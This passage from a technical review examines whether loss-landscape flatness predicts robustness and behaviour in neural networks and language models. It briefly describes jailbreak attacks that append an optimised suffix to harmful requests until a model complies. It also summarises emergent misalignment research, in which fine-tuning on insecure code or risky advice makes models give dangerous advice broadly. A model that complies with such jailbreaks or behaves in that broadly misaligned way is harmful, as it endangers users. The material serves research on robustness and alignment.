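However, this applies only to weights that multiply the input directly, which in a deep network are the first layer's weights. Later layers receive the output of earlier layers, which may amplify a small change to the input. If they do, flatness in a later layer's weights protects against much smaller input changes than it seems to.

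The matching weight change also depends on the input, since the matrix above contains x. It reproduces the effect for one input and changes the outputs for others in unrelated ways. Researchers usually average the loss over many examples, so the loss can look flat even when the model is very sensitive to changes in a few inputs. Random noise in the weights would also hardly test the matching change, because that change lies in one particular direction.

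### Flatness under attack in image models

Some research on images appears to support the link. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, often invisibly, to make a classifier mislabel it. Adversarial training creates such images during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, compared many variants of this method on CIFAR-10. The correlation between a model's sharpness and its loss on adversarial test images was 0.85, so flatter models were generally more robust.

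However, Stutz and colleagues measured the flatness of the loss on adversarial images. They moved each layer's weights in random directions, by up to half the length of the layer's weight vector, created new adversarial images for the perturbed model, and recorded how much the loss on such images rose. This measure already includes changes to the input, so the correlation they found with robustness doesn't show that flatness on ordinary images makes a model robust. They warn against expecting flatness on ordinary images to correlate with robustness.

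Even for the adversarial loss, the result depended on how flatness was measured. With worst-case weight changes, the correlation with robustness was 0.54, but the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian didn't correlate with robustness at all. Rescaling one model's weights changed that eigenvalue from 1,990 to either 505 or 7,936 without affecting the model's robustness. The flattest model in the main comparison misclassified 58.6% of images under attack, while a slightly sharper one, trained with extra unlabelled images, misclassified 48.9%.

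To run the equivalent test on a language model, researchers would find the most damaging rewording of each prompt, perturb the weights, search again, and measure how much the loss on the most damaging rewordings had risen.

### Why confident predictions look flat

Walter, Adilova and colleagues study the flatness of the ordinary loss in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (2025, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026). They measure it at a classifier's last layer, using a simplified form of relative flatness, the rescaled measure, that they call relative sharpness.

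The last layer multiplies a list of features, φ, by its weights, w, to get a logit for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, ŷ. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit of class j is ŷⱼ − 1 if j is the correct class, and ŷⱼ otherwise.

Curvature is the rate at which that slope changes as the logit rises. The 1 is a constant, so it drops out, which leaves ŷⱼ(1 − ŷⱼ) for every class, correct or not. The weight that connects feature i to class j changes the logit in proportion to φᵢ, so the curvature along that weight is ŷⱼ(1 − ŷⱼ)φᵢ². Adding these up over all the weights gives the trace of the Hessian, and multiplying by the squared length of the weights gives

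relative sharpness = ‖w‖² × Σⱼ ŷⱼ(1 − ŷⱼ) × ‖φ‖²

The correct label does not appear in this formula. The middle term depends only on how confident the model is, as the table shows for two classes.

| Prediction | Confidence term | Loss if the favoured class is right | Loss if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90/10 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99/1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

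If the weights and features have the same lengths, the 99/1 prediction is about 25 times flatter than the 50/50 one, whether it is right or wrong.

In a language model, the confidence term is close to 1 whenever many next tokens are plausible. The last layer will therefore tend to look sharp after "My favourite colour is" and flat after "The capital of France is", even if the model predicts both as well as possible.

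The loss can be steep even where its curvature is low. When the model gives 99% probability to a wrong class, the loss has almost no curvature, but its slope with respect to that class's logit is 0.99, close to the maximum.

### A guarantee close to each input

Walter and colleagues prove that flatness does give some protection. Suppose an attacker moves the input by a distance δ, and the earlier layers stretch any change by at most a factor L. The features then move by at most Lδ. If the features have length r or more, this is a relative change of at most Lδ/r. The last layer is linear in the features, so the linear argument works there, and the change acts like an equally large relative change in the last layer's weights. At a minimum, the loss can rise by at most

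δ²L²κ/(2r²) + δ³kmL⁶/(24r³)

where κ is the relative sharpness at that input, k is the number of classes and m is the number of features.

Flattening the model shrinks only the part of the bound that contains κ. The rest allows for the error in the quadratic approximation. For example, let L, r and κ all be 10, with 10 classes, 512 features and δ = 0.01. The part with κ is then 0.0005 and the rest is 0.21, so making the last layer perfectly flat would hardly improve the guarantee. In this example, even with κ = 0, the bound keeps the rise in loss below 0.1 only for changes shorter than about 0.008. Walter and colleagues don't intend the bound as a practical guarantee.

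The requirement that the loss be at a minimum is a bigger obstacle for language models. The slope of the loss must be zero for the individual input, but when a model spreads its probability over several plausible tokens, the slope is sizeable whichever of them comes next. Walter and colleagues also show that in simple rectified networks, all the curvature comes from the last layer. They note that this result doesn't hold for transformers, because attention can add curvature.

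### Flat regions where the model is wrong

To test the theory, Walter and colleagues trained image classifiers and then changed their sharpness without retraining, by multiplying the last layer's weights by a constant s. Suppose one of two classes leads by 2 logits, with a probability of 88%. At s = 5, the lead grows to 10 logits and the probability to 99.995%. The squared length of the weights grows 25-fold, but the confidence term shrinks by a factor of about 2,300, so relative sharpness falls by a factor of about 90.

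The first attack was so weak that the original network still classified 90% of test images correctly. Flattening the network greatly reduced how much it raised the loss, almost to zero at the largest values of s. As the attack moved an image, the loss stayed nearly constant and then shot up, at a distance that varied between images. This distance tended to be larger for images with lower sharpness at the start. These results support the local guarantee.

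A stronger attack, which could change each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255, made the original network misclassify every image. At s = 100, the flattened network classified 93% correctly under the same attack, as many as without an attack. Its probabilities were so close to 0 and 1 that the attack, which follows the slope of the loss, had almost no slope to follow. But the flattened network was still just as vulnerable. Adversarial images created for the original network fooled it every time, because scaling the logits doesn't change which class the network picks.

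Walter and colleagues also tracked sharpness during attacks on unscaled networks. It peaked near the boundary where the predicted class changes, then fell almost to zero while the loss kept rising. The adversarial images ended up in flat regions where the network was confident but wrong, which Walter and colleagues call the "Uncanny Valley". In a preliminary test, a single threshold on relative sharpness separated adversarial images from ordinary ones with 92% accuracy.

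Curvature may reveal little about robustness. An adversarially trained network had basins around images about 20 times as wide as those of an ordinary network, but its Hessian had a slightly higher trace, at 1.0 compared with 0.6.

Their evidence from language models is much more limited. They tracked sharpness during attacks on Vicuna, Llama-2 and Guanaco that add a string of text to a harmful request and keep editing that string to make the model comply. In example runs, sharpness rose and then fell, as it did for images, but it stayed in the thousands instead of dropping almost to zero.

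The scaling experiment has a close equivalent in language models, however. Users can often set a temperature, a number that divides the logits before the model picks a token. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 doubles every logit. If the model always picks the top token, this doesn't change its answer to any prompt, reworded or not, but it may change the curvature a great deal. So the curvature at the last layer can't by itself determine how sensitive those answers are to rewording.

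### Swapping tokens in a prompt

Chen and colleagues apply the linear argument at the other end of the network. A language model first looks up a vector for each token in a table of weights called the embedding matrix. Replacing one token with another gives the next layer a different vector. Keeping the original token but changing its entry in the table to the new token's vector would have the same effect on that layer. Swapping the tokens is therefore like moving the weights by the distance between the two vectors.

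In their smoothing theorem, they use this distance instead of how far fine-tuning moves the weights. For several swaps, they add the squared distances and take the square root. In their earlier example, the guaranteed score falls to one half at a distance of 0.0038. Token vectors in Qwen2.5-7B have 3,584 entries, so a swap stays within that distance only if the two tokens' entries typically differ by about 0.00006 or less. If they typically differ by 0.01, the distance is about 0.6 and the guarantee is useless.

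Chen and colleagues call this analysis heuristic and acknowledge that only a small fraction of swaps have negligible effects. Such swaps include those between certain punctuation marks, or between the same word with and without a leading space. A model that tolerated most swaps would be of little use, because it has to answer different questions differently.

They also exclude edits that greatly change how the text splits into tokens, such as random capital letters. This leaves out a lot of ordinary rewording. "Summarise this" and "Give me a short summary of this" have different numbers of tokens, and no change to the embedding matrix turns one into the other. The argument doesn't cover some single-word swaps either. If "bank" occurs twice in a prompt and a user replaces only one occurrence, changing the vector for "bank" would alter both.

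Chen and colleagues use the same argument in reverse to explain jailbreaks. If a small change to the embedding matrix breaks the model, some change to the input must produce the same vectors and break it too. But users may be unable to type that input, because it may be a blend of many tokens.

In their reply to Walter and colleagues, the researchers agree that flatness protects a model only locally and that confidence produces flatness. They argue that the local limit matters less for fine-tuning, because fine-tuning keeps the weights near their starting point, whereas an attacker can search widely for a prompt that works. They also regard confidence as useful when the model is right, because it helps preserve correct knowledge.

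This reply supports the claim that flatness protects against fine-tuning, but it removes much of the case that flatness protects against hostile prompts. Chen and colleagues nevertheless infer from their theorem that larger models, which have wider basins, resist jailbreaks better. That inference calls for caution, because jailbreaks worked on Llama-2-7B-chat in tests by Peng and colleagues even though its weights were well inside the safety basin.

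### Flattening only the weights that matter for safety

*Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether flattening the loss around a language model makes the model safer on unfamiliar prompts. Its method, ShaPO, changes preference training, in which a model learns to favour the safer answer in each pair.

Yang and colleagues first train a simple classifier to tell safe answers from unsafe ones using the model's internal features. They then select the 1% of neurons whose output vectors line up most closely with the direction the classifier learned. ShaPO limits SAM's uphill step to the weights of these neurons, then updates the whole model. They argue that flattening the loss across all the weights would restrict those that have little to do with safety.

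Fewer than 0.5% of neurons accounted for over 80% of the rise in loss under worst-case weight changes, much more than the same number of randomly chosen neurons. This fits the earlier evidence that weight changes in a few directions cause most of the damage.

The ShaPO researchers trained models on one collection of safety preferences and tested them on that collection and four others. In a separate test, they reversed some of the training labels. They report that ShaPO consistently made models safer than popular preference-training methods did.

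This is evidence that selective flattening can help with new requests. But a new collection contains different requests, not rewordings of the same ones, so the benefit may just be better generalisation. SAM's side effects could also contribute to it.

Yang and colleagues' theory also concerns changes to weights, not prompts. They estimate that the weights can move a distance of √(2(τ − L)/λ) before the model becomes unsafe, where τ is the highest acceptable loss, L is the current loss and λ is the largest curvature among the selected weights. Dividing λ by four doubles this distance, but using the distance to work out how much rewording the model can tolerate would take a further argument, like the one Chen and colleagues attempt.

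### Sharpness over prompts

Some researchers use "sharpness" for sensitivity to changes in the prompt. In *Beyond Magic Words*, Wan, Fu and colleagues (2025) base their "textual sharpness" on the worst loss among close paraphrases of a prompt. Their method, TARE, generates paraphrases and finds the one that does worst. A language model then proposes improved prompts, and TARE keeps the one whose worst paraphrase does best. TARE neither changes the model's weights nor needs access to them.

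In one setting, GPT-3.5 counted objects correctly 88.0% of the time with prompts from an earlier method, TextGrad, and 90.2% of the time with prompts from TARE. Llama 3 8B solved 81.8% of arithmetic problems with prompts from either method. These figures measure how well the chosen prompts work and are not evidence about the curvature of the loss over the weights.

Textual sharpness can differ between two prompts for the same model, so a single curvature figure for the model can't explain the difference. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), a study of 132,000 prompt variations, found that prompts with higher average performance were also more stable under changes of style. Confidence may be part of the reason, since a change of wording is less likely to change the model's most probable answer when that answer is much more probable than the alternatives.

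Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, measure the effect of the prompt more directly. They treat the log-probability of the next token as a function of the prompt and use its gradient to estimate how much it changes between two prompts. To a first approximation, the change is at most the length of the gradient times the distance between the prompts. If the gradient has length 2 and the prompts are 0.3 apart, the log-probability can fall by at most about 0.6, which would cut the probability by about 45%.

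This upper bound correlated strongly with an existing score for prompt sensitivity. Liu and Chu also found that the template around a question usually affected the logits more than the question did. Their bound uses the slope with respect to the prompt, whereas the Hessian contains curvatures with respect to the weights, so the correlation is no evidence that a flatter loss around the weights makes a model less sensitive to changes in its prompt.

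### What a test on prompts would need

A researcher could continue training three copies of one language model, each with a penalty on the curvature of its loss. The penalty would flatten the first copy's loss along changes to the embedding matrix that match common word swaps, the second's along random changes to that matrix, and the third's along changes to the last layer. The copies would have to match in accuracy and confidence.

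Each test prompt would need several rewordings, and people would have to check that the meaning stays the same. Some should swap single tokens, and others should change the prompt's length or order. For each one, the researcher would record whether the final answer changes and how much its probability changes.

If Chen and colleagues' argument holds in practice, the copy flattened along word swaps should keep its answers more often than the others, especially when the rewording only swaps tokens. If it does no better than the copy flattened along random changes, any benefit doesn't come from matching the weight changes to word swaps. Another copy with doubled logits would be an easy check on the curvature measure, because it picks the same top token as the original after every prompt. If the measure predicts different answers for this copy, it is measuring confidence.

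The researcher should also test whether curvature predicts sensitivity to rewording better than confidence alone or Liu and Chu's bound does. Jailbreaks need separate tests, because a model could keep its answer under 99 of 100 ordinary rewordings and an attacker could still use the one that changes it.

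## Does the loss measure behaviour?

Curvature describes the loss, so it reflects a model's behaviour only to the extent that the loss does. Doubling a model's logits, for example, changes the loss and its curvature but never changes which token the model ranks first. A change to the weights can also alter what the model writes while barely changing the average loss.

### How the loss and behaviour come apart

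Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 0.9, and a change to its weights cuts this to 0.6. The loss on that token rises from 0.11 to 0.51. But the other tokens share the remaining 0.4, so the right token is still the most likely one. If the model always picks the most likely token, it still picks the same one.

Now suppose the right token has a probability of 0.51 and the only alternative has 0.49, and the change swaps these probabilities. The loss rises by only 0.04, a tenth as much, but the model writes a different token, and the rest of its answer may differ too.

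The fall from 0.9 to 0.6 matters when an application draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, as many do, because the right token would then appear 60% of the time instead of 90%. The loss is a better guide to behaviour under this kind of sampling than when the model always picks its top token.

Averaging the loss over prompts can also hide a large change in behaviour. Suppose a behaviour matters on one prompt in 10,000, and the loss on those prompts rises by 5. The probability of the right token there falls by a factor of about 150, but the average loss rises by only 0.0005. Researchers comparing two training methods would usually consider them tied even if their average losses differed by twenty times that much.

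Averaging the loss over all prompts dilutes the curvature from rare prompts in proportion to their frequency. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is a request that the model ought to refuse. If the loss on these prompts has a curvature of 1,000 along some direction, and the loss on all other prompts has none, the average curvature is 0.1. A move of 0.1 along that direction raises the loss on the rare prompts by 5 and the average loss by 0.0005. The direction looks flat compared with one whose curvature is 100, yet a short step along it destroys the model's behaviour on the rare prompts.

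### Is the plateau in the model or in the scoring?

Chen and colleagues found basins under random noise when they marked each answer right or wrong. When they scored Qwen2.5-7B by likelihood instead, the plateau disappeared and the curve was smooth. They say Peng and colleagues' tests also used likelihoods, which they think explains why exam performance changed gradually in those tests.

A pass-or-fail score has no useful curvature, because its second derivative is zero except where an answer changes, and there it is undefined. Researchers who study basins therefore measure their widths, while those who compute Hessians use the loss, and the two groups can describe the region around the same model quite differently.

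Testing a model by marking its answers discards information in two steps. Picking the top token discards the probabilities, and marking the answer discards the wording. The first step is part of the model's behaviour if the model always picks its top token in use, but the second is part of the test.

Chen and colleagues argue that the plateau is more than a threshold effect, because the wording often changes inside the basin while the answer stays correct. If noise merely left every top token in place, the text would stay the same. In their documented example, they added noise to Qwen2.5-7B nine times and asked each noisy copy for a plan to hack into a government database. They always picked the top token and compared the answers with the original. Every noisy copy refused, but in different words, and one offered advice on protecting data instead.

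This example shows that the model can reach the same outcome by different routes. But it is a single prompt, and refusals are easy to preserve because many different sentences count as a refusal. If noise has a 5% chance of changing the wording at each of 20 points, the exact text survives only 36% of the time, but the safety score stays the same as long as every alternative is also a refusal. An arithmetic answer or a working program can vary much less and still be correct. The example's stated noise, σ = 0.01, is also well above the level at which the same model could no longer solve any coding tasks, so refusing seems to be far less sensitive to noise than programming.

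Comparing model sizes gives better evidence that the model matters. Under the same scoring, the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion weights, has no clear basin, while the larger ones do, so the scoring alone can't explain the difference. Chen and colleagues also report wider basins for easier tests, so the task matters too. The most reasonable reading is that marking answers right or wrong produces the flat top, and the model and the task determine how wide it is.

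A model's answers can change while its score stays the same. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MMLU, a test of general exam questions, stayed at 0.76 with noise of up to σ = 0.0015. The score would also have stayed at 0.76 if the noisy model had missed 100 questions it used to get right and correctly answered 100 it used to miss. To rule this out, researchers would have to record which answers changed.

### Emergent misalignment

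When people fine-tune a model on a narrow task, the loss on that task doesn't determine most of the model's other behaviour. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned on insecure code gave dangerous advice. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning causes broad misbehaviour. Other researchers have since produced the same effect by training models on risky financial advice and on bad medical advice.

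In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. In principle, a model that is reckless only about money could fit this data as well as one that is reckless about everything. They looked for runs that fitted the data equally well but behaved better on other topics, using learning rates that fell once, restarted or cycled during training.

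Other language models then rated the answers from 0 to 100, once for alignment with human values and once for harmlessness. The researchers looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better rating, and recorded the largest gap.

| Test questions | Number of questions | Largest gap, alignment | Largest gap, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 24 | 14.43 | 15.72 |
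| Harmfulness | 320 | 1.49 | 2.14 |
| General | 24 | 9.91 | 18.76 |
| General | 200 | 4.13 | 4.05 |

The gaps shrank as the number of questions grew, which suggests that most of the large gaps were due to chance. Zhang and colleagues report finding no meaningful alternative minimum. The runs may all have reached the same minimum, or different minima with the same bad behaviour.

The fine-tuning loss was quite informative about behaviour in these runs. Its correlation with the alignment rating was 0.84 on the 320 harmfulness questions and 0.51 on the 200 general ones. Runs with a lower loss, which had fitted the bad advice more closely, tended to behave worse. But a single training loss doesn't show how much the damage differed between the two sets of questions. Averaged over the runs, harmlessness was about 22 out of 100 on the harmfulness questions and 68 on the general ones.

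The narrow solution may still exist, because changing the learning rate is a weak way to look for it, as a small example shows. Let a be the strength of a push towards reckless advice on every subject, and b the strength of a push that acts only on questions about money, with half the effect. The fine-tuning loss is ½(a + ½b − 1)². A model with a = 1 and b = 0 gives reckless advice on every subject, and one with a = 0 and b = 2 gives it only about money. Both have zero loss and the same Hessian, with eigenvalues of 1.25 and 0.

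If a and b both start at 0, every step of gradient descent changes a by twice as much as b. Any learning-rate schedule that converges therefore ends at a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, a mostly general solution. To reach the narrow solution, a developer would have to add a penalty for changing the answers to other questions. Real fine-tuning is less regular than this, so the schedule might matter more, but failing to find a narrow solution by varying the schedule doesn't show that none exists.

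The narrow solution in the example also lies twice as far from the start as the general one. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar result from *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), in which Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that the general solution was much easier to reach, judging by measures of efficiency and stability. If the general solution also tolerates larger changes to its weights, then flatness helps to preserve the misbehaviour and makes the model harder to repair.

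The model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts where the damage will spread. Zhang and colleagues recorded this activity as the model read each test question, and from it they could predict between 20% and 50% of the variation in ratings after fine-tuning.

### Measuring changes in the outputs

One remedy is to replace the loss with a direct comparison of outputs. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, define a "behavioral loss" as the average squared difference between the outputs of the changed model and those of the original:

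behavioural loss = average over inputs x of ‖f(x; new weights) − f(x; original weights)‖²

Two sets of weights can have the same loss but compute different functions, unless that loss is the lowest possible. For example, suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 0.8 on one prompt and 0.4 on another, and gives the remaining probability to a single wrong token each time. If a change to the weights swaps these two probabilities, the average loss stays at 0.57, but the most likely token changes on both prompts.

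For language models, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest using the KL divergence instead of the squared difference. The KL divergence is how much higher the changed model's loss is than the original's on text drawn from the original's probabilities. In the example it averages 0.36. It is zero only if all the probabilities stay the same.

Using the behavioural loss also avoids the problem that language models are not at minima of their training loss. The difference between a model and itself is zero, so the original weights are always at a minimum of the behavioural loss. When KL divergence is used to measure the difference, the Hessian of the behavioural loss at those weights is the Fisher matrix.

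The choice of inputs still matters. In the example of reckless advice, comparing outputs only on questions about money wouldn't distinguish the narrow solution from the general one. The comparison has to include questions on other subjects, and somebody has to think of those questions first.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measure the size of the region around a model's trained weights where its outputs stay nearly the same. They move outwards from the trained weights in straight lines until the average KL divergence from the original outputs reaches 0.01. They then estimate the probability that randomly initialised weights would fall inside this region. For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, the probability is about 1 in 10^360,000,000.

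Such volumes are very hard to estimate. Suppose a region extends 1 unit along half its axes and 0.01 along the other half. In many dimensions, a random line from its centre leaves the region after about 0.014 units, because the short axes limit its length, while a ball of the same volume has a radius of 0.1. Estimating the volume from such lines therefore makes the radius about seven times too small. With 31 million dimensions, this makes the volume too small by a factor with about 26 million digits. Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by sampling flatter directions more often, but they say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the true volume.

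They also compared two image classifiers, one of which they had "poisoned" by training it to do badly on a set of held-out images. By the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller volume, even when they measured outputs on ordinary training images, where the two networks behaved alike. The volume can therefore reveal a difference that the outputs on those images don't. But it doesn't show what the difference is, and a small volume isn't necessarily a bad sign, because the volume for Pythia 31M also shrank throughout ordinary training.

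### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, studies models in which many settings of the weights give the same function. Its main measure of a trained model is the local learning coefficient, λ. Take all the nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume of this set shrinks roughly in proportion to

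ε^λ

Dividing ε by 100 divides the volume by 10 if λ is ½, and by 100 if λ is 1. Each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds ½ to λ, each direction in which it rises as the fourth power adds ¼, and a direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing.

| Loss | Curvature along x and y | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 50x² | 100 and 0 | ½ |
| 50x² + y⁴ | 100 and 0 | ¾ |
| 50x² + 0.5y² | 100 and 1 | 1 |
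| 50x² + 50y² | 100 and 100 | 1 |

So λ depends on how many directions the data constrain, and very little on how tightly the data constrain them. The first two losses have the same Hessian at zero but different coefficients, while the last two have the same coefficient but different Hessians.

The learning coefficient λ avoids the objection that rewriting a model can change its curvature at will. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that smooth, reversible changes of coordinates leave λ the same. In the two-weight model whose output depends on the product ab, λ is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). But like the rescaled sharpness measures, λ doesn't capture how differently these two versions respond to noise of a fixed size.

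*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that the coefficient can differ between models with similar training losses. Suppose one model stores the sums of all pairs of digits from 0 to 9 as 100 separate weights, and another computes ax + by with a = b = 1. Both answer every question correctly, but the coefficient is 50 for the table and 1 for the rule. According to *Patterning* (2026), Bayesian inference favours the solution with the lower coefficient when the losses are equal. However, a model that subtracts, with a = 1 and b = −1, also has a coefficient of 1, so the coefficient doesn't show which rule a model has learned.

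It also doesn't settle the case of emergent misalignment, because the narrow and general solutions in the example above lie on the same line of zero loss and have the same λ of ½.

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) tested the coefficient on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They measured how much they could compress saved checkpoints, by rounding the weights and by other methods, before the loss rose by a set amount. Models with higher coefficients were generally less compressible, and for rounding the relationship was linear over much of training.

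They argue that the number of free directions matters more for compression than the curvature of the Hessian. Their theorem holds in the limit of unlimited data, as the tolerance ε goes to zero, but at a practical tolerance curvature can matter just as much. The number of digits needed to specify a weight grows with −log(volume). With ε = 0.01, constraining one more direction adds ½ ln 100, or about 2.3, to −log(volume), and so does making that direction 100 times more curved.

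Bushnaq and colleagues make the related point that how much a direction adds to λ depends on the scale at which it is measured. Their example is the loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. If c is 0.1, the fourth-power term dominates once w is above 0.1, and the direction behaves as if it added ¼ to λ. Much closer to zero, the quadratic term dominates and the direction adds ½. They propose measuring λ for the behavioural loss at a chosen tolerance, but leave open how to choose that tolerance.

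Nobody knows the true coefficient of a large transformer, so researchers estimate it by sampling weights near the trained ones and averaging their loss. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) found that the standard sampling settings moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. An estimate made with those settings describes a region where the model no longer behaves like the trained one. (Ji, Wang and Sun are not the group behind the elasticity experiments.)

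They also show what the estimate becomes if the loss is quadratic. With μᵢ for the curvature along direction i, and s for a number set by the sampling, it is

½ Σᵢ sμᵢ/(1 + sμᵢ)

If s is 100, a direction with curvature 1 adds 0.495, close to the full ½, and one with curvature 0.0001 adds 0.005. The formula gives the number of constrained directions when s is very large and is proportional to the trace when s is very small. Depending on the settings, an estimated coefficient can therefore measure anything from the number of constrained directions to the average curvature.

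### Curvature and memorised text

A language model can recite some passages from its training data word for word. Earlier research found that the loss on a single memorised example tends to be sharp, because a small change to the weights breaks the recitation. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) shows that memorisation is instead associated with flat directions when the loss is averaged over many examples.

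Averaging the loss over passages can make a direction that matters a lot to one passage look flatter than a direction that matters slightly to all of them. Suppose each of 10,000 passages has a curvature of 1,000 along a direction that affects no other passage, and every passage has a curvature of 1 along one shared direction. The averaged loss then has a curvature of 0.1 along each passage's own direction and 1 along the shared one.

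Merullo and colleagues used this to edit OLMo-2 7B. They estimated average curvature from about 20 million tokens, split weight matrices in three late layers into components, and removed the components with the lowest curvature. The model recited 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages exactly before the edit and 3.4% afterwards. It kept its other abilities to very different degrees.

| Ability | Share of the original score kept |
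|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95% to 106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93% to 99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74% to 86% |
| Mathematics | 66% to 74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3% to 16% |

The edit raised the model's perplexity on general text from 19.0 to 22.8, an increase in loss of 0.18. That increase alone doesn't show that the model lost nearly all its ability to recite text and about a third of its mathematical ability, while its logical ability stayed intact. On one word problem, the edited model wrote the same working as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

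The edit removed the components with the lowest average curvature, and the model still lost particular skills, so a flat direction isn't necessarily unused. However, removing whole components is a much larger change than the small moves that curvature describes.

It is less clear how much of the success depends on curvature. Merullo and colleagues also tried a method that ranks components by their size in the weight matrix and ignores the loss. In the 7-billion-weight model, it worked about as well as the curvature method. It left exact recitation at 3.0% for training passages and 17.5% for famous quotations, compared with 3.4% and 16.1% for the curvature method. Curvature had a clearer advantage in a model with a billion weights, where recitation of quotations fell to 27.7% with the curvature method and 39.6% with the other.

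The results also don't show how the model does arithmetic. It might have memorised the sums or calculate them with components that few other tasks use. Either would produce low average curvature, and Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

### From geometry to mechanism

All these measures reduce the effect of many possible weight changes to a number or a ranking. A mechanism is a sequence of steps inside the model, and different mechanisms can produce the same number. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) describes a version of the learning coefficient that covers only a chosen part of the data, which could stop a rare behaviour from being averaged out. But it would still measure how tightly that behaviour constrains the weights, not how the model produces it.

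Researchers usually find the steps by switching off one component, or replacing its output, and seeing what changes. Ji and colleagues compared this approach with a geometric one by studying how Pythia-1B matches brackets, as in "( [ ] )". They followed the model's 144 components through 154 checkpoints. They first identified a five-stage circuit for the task using interventions alone, then measured the curvature of the model's outputs with respect to each component's weights.

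When a component's average curvature changed between neighbouring checkpoints, its causal effect on the task tended to change too, with a median rank correlation of 0.51. Much of this correlation came from a trend shared across the whole model, so it is weaker evidence about particular components than it first appears. A count of constrained directions was more specific to each component, but it did not track the growth of a circuit component that had already formed. Ji and colleagues say that geometry alone cannot show which computation a change reflects.

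The scoring also mattered here. The final model chose the correct closing bracket only 59.5% of the time, mostly because it opened a new bracket instead, which was often a legal continuation. It ranked the correct bracket first 86% of the time when only the four kinds of closing bracket were compared. A researcher who used only the first figure might conclude that the model had barely learned to match brackets.

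Interventions can also mislead, because if two components can do the same job, switching off either one may change very little. Measuring pairwise curvature, or how changing one component alters the effect of changing another, can help with this. In Pythia-1B, it tracked how the effect of removing two components together differed from the effects of removing them separately.
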